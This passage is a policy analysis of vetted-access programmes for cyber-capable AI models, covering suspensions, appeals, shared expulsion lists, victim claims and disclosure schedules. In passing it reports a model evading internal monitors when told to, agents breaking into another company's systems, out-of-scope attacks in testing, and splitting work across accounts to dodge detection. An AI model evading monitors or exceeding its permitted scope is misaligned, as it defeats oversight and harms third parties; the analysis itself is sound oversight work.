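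For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government could have ordered that fix with a short deadline. This would have left a known weakness open for up to two weeks, which is acceptable if Anthropic was right that weaker public models could do the same work, but much less so if it was wrong. The classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often, so some defenders who got Fable back found it less useful than before.

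Anthropic could have been better prepared to separate users affected by a legal restriction from those who were not. In a vetted programme, the provider can ask each organisation to keep a separate workspace for staff whom a given restriction would not affect, and then leave that workspace on. However, nationality records are sensitive, and some members of a mixed team would still lose access. It would be safer for the employer to keep the records and certify the workspace than for the provider to collect everyone's passport details.

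Customers need a fallback whatever the reason for a suspension. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to check which internal tools call the models, including through aliases and automatic routing. A security team should also try its most urgent tasks on the fallback, so that it learns before an attack whether the weaker model refuses to analyse live malware.

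### The August 2026 Daybreak error

In August OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its own verification process and removed Daybreak Blue from the individual accounts affected. It apologised and told those users to verify again, with no guarantee that they would get their access back. In its notice, OpenAI did not describe the fault or say how many people lost access.

If the fault approved people without properly verifying them, some may have been ineligible, and OpenAI would have had good reason to repeat the checks. But it could have let them keep Daybreak Blue for two weeks while they verified again, and removed only those who failed or did not respond. The tier leaves most safeguards in place, so the risk would have been modest. OpenAI could still have immediately cut off any account that showed signs of misuse.

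OpenAI also assessed the new applications under its current requirements. Someone who had qualified in the spring could therefore fail in August because the rules had changed, even though OpenAI had caused the need to reapply. It would be fairer to judge these applicants by the rules that applied to existing members, including any extra time to meet new requirements.

OpenAI handled a planned change better. In August it gave individual members until 1 September to add a physical security key, and later extended the deadline to 1 October. This gave people who had done nothing wrong time to buy a key and keep working, and those affected by OpenAI's mistake deserved at least as much time.

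### Notice, reasons and a second look

At the time of the error, OpenAI's verification did not allow retries or appeals. By late November it sometimes offered another attempt. Support staff still cannot override a decision or explain the checks behind it, so an honest applicant may have to guess what went wrong. But when an individual loses approval over a plan or security setting, the notice identifies the unmet requirement, which makes the problem much easier to fix.

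A fair notice of suspected misuse would state which access the provider has suspended, which rule it thinks the user broke, and the date and project concerned. It can omit the classifier's thresholds, because revealing them would help an attacker. "Possible exploit use against an unlisted target on 4 March" gives an honest tester enough detail to respond, unlike "Violation of our policies".

The June order shows why written reasons matter. Anthropic did not get the specifics in writing, so it had to work out which report the government meant before it could respond. Six days later, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) was still asking how the department distinguished one advanced model from another.

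The user also needs a way to submit evidence without exposing clients. Smaller testing firms can already support an application to Anthropic with a redacted statement of work or test report. The same documents would help on appeal, particularly if the client confirmed the dates and targets. A provider that acts on a safety signal alone should accept this evidence before it asks for the underlying conversation.

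Appeals need deadlines because a slow appeal can do as much damage as an expulsion. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Account Ban Appeal* warned that replies would be slower than normal and gave no date. Anthropic now aims to decide new applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, although Red Team reviews are running late. Similar limits seem achievable for appeals, since the company has already vetted the user. A reviewer could look at the suspension within two working days and reach a decision within ten. If the provider misses the second deadline, it should restore at least defensive access unless it can point to a continuing danger.

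The second reviewer should not have made the first decision and should have the power to reverse it. They should also be independent of the provider's sales and product staff. Anthropic sells its own security product, so a security firm it expels might reasonably suspect a commercial motive. Hiring an outside reviewer for every warning would be expensive, but it would be worthwhile before expelling an organisation.

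Some defensive work is too urgent to wait until a suspension is resolved. If criminals attack a hospital on a Friday while its security contractor is suspended, the provider could keep the suspension in place and give a named hospital employee 72 hours of access to malware analysis and patch checking. Exploit development would be off and all outside connections blocked. If the hospital agreed, a reviewer would read the logs as the work went on.

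### When to suspend before hearing the user

An intruder can use the time before a hearing to produce more exploits or delete evidence, and a short suspension harms an honest user much less than a successful attack may harm a victim. These are good reasons to suspend access before the hearing, but only if the chance of misuse is high enough.

A simple calculation shows how high. Let p be the probability that the account is being misused, H the harm that a suspension would prevent if it is, and C the harm that a suspension would do if it is not. The provider should suspend when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

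p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

If H is ten times C, the threshold for suspension is about 9%. In the invented programme described earlier, 8% of the accounts flagged by the first check were really misused, which is just too few to justify suspension. Among accounts flagged by both checks, 62% were misused, which is well above the threshold.

Expulsion requires much stronger evidence than suspension. The suspension has already stopped the immediate danger, so expulsion adds less protection, and it does far more harm to an innocent user. If that harm is nine times the added benefit of expelling a guilty user, the provider needs to be 90% sure of guilt. A suspension also does more harm the longer it lasts. A firm may lose an afternoon's work on the first day and its main client by the third week, so evidence that was strong enough to suspend it may not be strong enough to keep it suspended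 that long.

In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the US Supreme Court allowed a regulator to suspend an indicted bank official before giving him a hearing. A grand jury had already found grounds to charge him, which gave some assurance that the suspension was not baseless, and the law entitled him to a prompt hearing afterwards. Such constitutional rules do not bind a private AI company, but both safeguards would suit a vetted programme. A single topic alert gives much less assurance than an indictment, so the provider should look for a second, independent sign before suspending a user.

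A suspension should end after a few days unless a person renews it with written reasons. Suspension is the wrong response to the provider's own paperwork errors, because there is usually no attack in progress to stop.

### Should providers share expulsions?

Attackers already use several AI services, and a person expelled by one provider can apply to another the same day. If the first provider has good evidence of an attack, sharing it would make the second safer. In June, Anthropic pledged to notify the US government of significant misuse patterns. This helps with new methods of attack, but other providers still don't learn from it which users to refuse.

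A shared list of names could easily become a blacklist, as the card payment industry shows. When a bank drops a shop for suspected fraud or certain other reasons, it adds the shop to Mastercard's MATCH list, which other banks check before they accept a new merchant. An entry normally lasts five years, and generally only the bank that made it can have it removed, so a wrongly listed shop depends on its accuser to clear it. Because so few companies provide advanced cyber models, a small testing firm could go out of business if two of them refused it.

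Credit reporting is a better model because American consumers can dispute an entry on their credit report, and the agency generally has 30 days to investigate. An AI list could work the same way if members could see their entries, challenge them before someone other than the accuser, and have corrections sent to every provider that received the original.

The list should also be narrow. Anthropic may refuse an organisation for reasons that don't involve misconduct, such as the laws where it operates or because it mainly serves military or police customers. In August, researchers lost access to Daybreak Blue through OpenAI's error, and a list that recorded only "access removed" would have made it look like their fault. Providers should share names only after confirmed serious misuse and a completed appeal, and each entry should expire. During a live attack, they could quickly exchange technical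 details, such as a network address linked to a stolen key, without accusing anyone.

The receiving provider should still make its own decision. If competitors agreed to refuse the same customers automatically, they might also break competition law.

### What victims can claim

The payment company in the hospital example has no contract with the provider and probably none with the tester. Its clearest claim is against the person who broke in. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue an intruder, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. They must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. A provider that deletes prompts after 30 days may destroy the best evidence long before that deadline, unless the victim asks in time for the prompts to be kept.

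A claim against the provider is much harder. The same act bars suits under it for negligently designed software. Under ordinary negligence law, the victim would have to show that the provider owed the victim a duty of care, breached that duty and so caused the loss. The provider would argue that the tester's crime caused the loss. The victim could answer that the provider had restricted the model because it foresaw exactly this crime, and the case would be stronger still if staff had ignored an alarm.

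Under the EU's new product liability rules, software counts as a product and a person harmed by a defect need not prove negligence. The rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and cover death, injury and some damage to property and personal data. A patient hurt when an attack disabled a hospital system might have a claim if they could show that the AI model was defective and caused the injury. The hospital could not use these rules to recover its own losses, because only individuals can claim.

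Programme contracts could fill some gaps in the law. The provider could require users in its most permissive tiers to carry insurance that pays victims directly, and could promise to preserve logs when a victim sends credible evidence of an attack. Insurance would be expensive for small firms, so the amount required should increase with the level of access. An individual who analyses malware at home does not need the same cover as a company that tests power grids.

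## What should be disclosed about these controls, and to whom?

Providers decide for themselves how much to publish about most of the controls described so far. Applicants, the public, regulators and independent auditors all have reason to want more disclosure, but they need different information, and some of what auditors need would help attackers if it were public.

### What each audience needs

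An applicant has to decide whether to hand over identity documents, accept monitoring and build its work around a model it could lose access to. It needs to know who qualifies, how many similar applicants the provider turns down and how long a decision takes. It also needs to know what the provider monitors, who may read the records and how to contest a mistake.

OpenAI's help pages describe some of these controls in great detail. The troubleshooting guide names two security keys, the TrustKey T110 and T120, that individual members cannot use. OpenAI does not state how many people it refuses. Its overview for applicants covers the tiers and the permitted work, but not what the company monitors. Applicants have to look for that in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) or in the press. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, officials said the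 new model would check in with OpenAI more often during high-risk requests. Before applying, a testing firm would want to know what those check-ins reveal about its clients.

Applicants also need to know whether a document is still current. In the September system card, OpenAI reported that Daybreak Blue raised the share of exploit-writing tasks that Astra completed from 2.4% to 92%. But by 30 November, OpenAI was telling applicants that Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users unless their organisation also has approval for Red. A security team that applied for Blue because of the card could find that Astra still declines most of this work. A dated list of changes for each tier, like the one OpenAI already keeps for the card, would prevent this.

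A breach may harm members of the public, so they need to know roughly how many people have the capability, how often someone misuses it and how quickly the provider finds out. They also need an address for reporting a suspected attack, but they do not need the names of programme participants.

A regulator needs exact figures, names in serious cases, and the same definitions from every company. If one company counts flagged messages and another counts flagged accounts, the first may appear to have a hundred times as much misuse. GAO reported in November that no widely accepted criteria existed for assessing the offensive or defensive capabilities of generative AI, and that several experts saw insufficient data sharing as a key challenge.

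An auditor has to check whether the provider's figures are true, and so needs a sample of case files, the records of who approved each member, the log of what reviewers opened, and permission to test the monitoring without warning the staff who run it.

### A disclosure schedule

A provider could publish the figures below every six months, separately for each tier. OpenAI has already committed to deciding every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models.

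| Figure | What it would reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants admitted and refused | How many people have the capability, and how selective the provider is | Few refusals may mean weak checks, or clear rules that put off unsuitable applicants |
| Retention period, and the share of traffic it covers | How far back an investigator can look | A headline figure of 30 days hides customers with an exemption |
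| Accounts flagged | How often the monitoring reacts | In an attack-testing tier, most flags may concern authorised work |
| Human reviews, and the share that cleared the user | Whether anyone follows up the flags | A quick glance counts the same as a full investigation |
| Confirmed misuse, by kind of breach | What goes wrong, and who is responsible | Zero may mean that nobody looked |
| Median and longest detection lag | How long misuse continues unnoticed | It leaves out breaches that nobody has found |
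| Suspensions and revocations, by reason | How the provider uses its powers | Few may mean good vetting or poor detection |
| Appeals, reversals and time taken | How often the provider wrongly cuts people off | Few appeals may mean that users have given up |
| Unauthorised access, including through vendors | Whether people get round admission altogether | A provider that searches harder will report more |
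| Planted test cases, and the number caught | What share of misuse the monitoring finds | Testers may plant only the kinds of misuse they expect |

Nobody can interpret the number of revocations without the planted tests. Suppose two programmes each publicly report revoking six accounts for misuse, all found by their own monitoring. Independent testers then plant 40 harmless imitations of misuse in each programme. The first programme catches 30 of them, or 75%, so its six revocations suggest about 8 misused accounts in total (6 ÷ 0.75), of which it missed about 2. The second catches only 4, or 10%, which suggests about 60 misused accounts, of which it missed about 54.

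These estimates are rough. With 40 tests, the second programme's true detection rate could plausibly be from 4% to 23%, which gives a total between 26 and 150 misused accounts. Real attackers may also be harder to catch than the imitations. Still, even the lowest estimate is about three times the first programme's total.

The median detection lag is misleading in a new programme. After six months, the provider cannot have found a breach that lasted longer than six months, so the figure will look good however weak the monitoring is. Later, a better detector may find some old breaches and raise the median, which outsiders could mistake for worse monitoring. The provider should therefore revise its earlier figures and state how many cases each median is based on, since a median of three cases is just the lag of the middle one.

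Even a count of members needs a definition. A blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), says Project Glasswing widened in June to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, but SiliconANGLE reported that 150 were added, which implies a total of about 200. Neither number measures how many people at those organisations could use the model.

Providers should report reversals separately because a provider can make mistakes that have nothing to do with misuse. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user reported losing Daybreak Blue through the August verification error after having it for more than a month, then being told they were ineligible when they reapplied. The account is unverified and may be unusual. OpenAI could show how common such cases are by publishing how many people lost access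 through the error, how many reapplied and how many got it back.

Providers should also report the figures separately by who holds the logs. If many customers moved to arrangements where only they can read the text, confirmed misuse could fall sharply even if people's behaviour did not change.

### What the companies publish now

The table compares the schedule with the three companies' help pages, system cards, risk reports, frameworks and threat reports as of late November 2026. "Absent" means these documents give no such figure for vetted users, though a company may have mentioned one elsewhere.

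| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users admitted | Partly: "thousands" in Daybreak | Partly: number of Glasswing organisations | Absent |
| Applicants refused | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Retention period | Published | Published | Published |
| Flags and human reviews | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Confirmed misuse | Partly: selected cases | Partly: selected cases | Partly: selected cases |
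| Median detection lag | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Revocations | Absent | Partly: bans across all services | Absent |
| Appeals and reversals | Absent | Partly: totals across all services | Absent |
| Unauthorised access | Partly: incidents with its own agents | Partly: the Mythos case and four test incidents | Absent |
| Tests of the monitoring | Partly: tests on selected cases | Partly: tests of classifiers | Partly: research on detectors |

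The companies publish more about their rules than about how they apply them. Anthropic comes closest to reporting revocations and appeals. Its Transparency Hub has given half-yearly totals of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals for its services as a whole. Those totals include spammers and other ordinary abusers, so readers can learn almost nothing from them about a few thousand vetted security professionals. But they show that the company can compile such figures and is willing to publish them.

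OpenAI's system cards contain more information about the models than about their users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports a test of whether the model would attack a service outside its permitted scope. It did not attack in 99.93% of runs without safety instructions and in all runs with them. This is a good result, but 0.07% is 7 failures in every 10,000 runs, and heavily used agents may often be in a position to attack such services. The test did not cover users who deliberately give the model a false scope.

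The Astra card describes how OpenAI tested its misuse monitors on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations chosen by its investigators, and synthetic examples. These tests are a sensible way to compare one version with the next, but they do not show how much misuse by Daybreak members goes unnoticed, because OpenAI chose the cases for their difficulty or to fill gaps.

The card also explains what happens to an account that crosses a risk threshold. The account may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one, and OpenAI may then tighten the blocks, restrict the capability or ban the account. The enforcement section has no figures for how many accounts reach each stage. OpenAI could add them without revealing the thresholds.

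OpenAI could report the results of its monitoring in the way the card reports a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. Readers can see both kinds of error and compare them with those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused fewer of the dangerous requests (66.2%) and allowed more of the harmless ones (99%).

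OpenAI has become quicker to publish system cards for its restricted models. It released GPT-5.6-Cyber in August with the system card to follow later, The Next Web reported. OpenAI's 5 November launch post, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, already linked to that model's card. Without a card at launch, customers might have to decide whether to use a model before they can read about its risks.

A provider could make its threat reports more informative by stating how many cases it had confirmed in the same period and how many involved vetted users.

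### What the law and voluntary commitments require

Four instruments come closest to requiring disclosure about these controls.

| Instrument | What it requires | Does it reach controls on admitted users? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Only if the developer treats vetted access as a way of reducing catastrophic risk |
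| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign it | A framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office; public summaries where necessary | Partly: it names access for vetted users as an example of a safety measure |
| Illinois law | Audits from 2028 | Not specifically |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Not specifically |

Under SB 53, a developer must follow its published framework, review it every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The report on each model must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and outside evaluators' role in it, and state any "generally applicable" conditions on using the model. Conditions that apply only to vetted users arguably fall outside that phrase.

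A published framework can disclose little about vetted access. The May 2026 edition of OpenAI's framework covers classifiers, human review, investigations and incident response, but never mentions trusted-access users. OpenAI promises a public changelog within 30 days of a material update to the framework. But if the framework doesn't cover vetted access, that promise doesn't apply when OpenAI changes Daybreak's rules. The Next Web made a similar criticism of the company's separate Preparedness Framework, saying it governs a model's capability but not who gets access to the model.

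The EU Code goes further, since signatories that rely on vetting to make a model safe should explain this to the AI Office. But it does not require them to count refusals or revocations, and it lets them remove sensitive details from the public summary.

Illinois could add independent checking. But if auditors there only assess whether a developer follows its own framework, they will not examine vetted access unless the framework covers it. A law could avoid this by listing the controls that every audit must test.

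President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord on 29 September. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Under the accord, an external auditor could examine a vetted-access programme, but nobody could sue a company for leaving the programme out of the audit.

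Pressure for stronger rules has continued. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reported on a letter of 13 October in which Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to develop measurable safety standards and to open testing to universities and qualified outside evaluators. Their proposals cover AI agents that exceed their permissions, one of the three kinds of breach in a vetted programme, but the letter is not binding. Johnson also noted that the government had not published its safety-testing agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether it covered vetted users.

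### Would disclosure help attackers?

In the Astra card, OpenAI says its description of the safeguards is a public summary of a longer internal report and omits details that could help attackers. This concern is reasonable. If a provider revealed that its monitoring catches 90% of stolen accounts but only 40% of projects split across four accounts, an attacker would open four accounts.

Disclosure could also expose customers. Thieves who saw a list of firms with access to exploit-writing models would know whose credentials to steal. Even a number can identify a customer if few organisations belong to a tier. If a provider reported one revocation in its tier for testing power grids, people in that industry might guess which firm had lost access.

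Much of this objection does not apply to aggregate figures, because an attacker learns almost nothing useful from the number of appeals, the share of refused applicants or the total number of human reviews. In the same card, OpenAI discloses two facts that would be more useful to an attacker. Its misalignment monitoring cannot link certain API requests into one sequence, and Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to. OpenAI was right to publish both, since customers need to know the limits of its monitoring. But having done so, it cannot easily claim that the number of successful appeals is too dangerous to release.

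Small numbers need more care. A provider could report any count below five as "fewer than 5", but readers may be able to work out the hidden number from the other figures. If a programme reports 12 revocations in total, with 6 and 5 in two of its three tiers, the third must have had 1. To prevent this, the provider would have to hide a second figure or combine the tiers.

The overall detection rate is the hardest figure to decide who should see. The public most needs to know it when it is low, but that is also when publishing it would most encourage attackers. Delaying publication can help. The provider could give the rate to the regulator and auditor immediately, then publish it once it has fixed the weakness or after 90 days, whichever comes first. As in the coordinated disclosure of software flaws, the deadline stops a company from putting off an embarrassing repair indefinitely.

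Providers should not delay disclosing information that people need before they apply or while they are using the model. For example, a provider should tell members before it changes who may read the logs. OpenAI advises companies to confirm their data-retention terms before their first piece of work, which they can do only if the terms they are given are current.

More sensitive material can go into a confidential annex for auditors and, where necessary, regulators. The annex would contain detection rates for each technique, the thresholds for action, exact figures for small tiers and a sample of case files. The public would get the auditor's overall conclusion and the number of serious problems the provider had not yet fixed.

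How useful an annex is depends on how independent the auditor is. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in September that METR had investigated, at OpenAI's invitation, the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Johnson explains that researchers in this position may publish some findings, such as those about potentially catastrophic risks, but that nondisclosure agreements restrict what they can say about the rest. Most breaches of a vetted programme would not be catastrophic, so an auditor on similar terms might be unable to tell anyone that a provider had ignored dozens of alerts.

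The contract should therefore let the auditor publish its conclusion without the provider's approval. The provider could ask the auditor to remove client secrets or unrepaired flaws, and the auditor would state how many passages it had removed and why. California's SB 53 similarly requires developers that redact the documents they must publish to describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years.

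Auditors also need a way to check programmes in which customers hold the logs. According to Channel Insider, OpenAI planned a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing for September. Such a paper can explain how the system is supposed to work, but somebody still has to test the running version. An auditor could set up a dummy company with its own storage, apply in the ordinary way and run the planted cases from there. This would involve no real client's text and would also show whether the provider checks its applicants properly.
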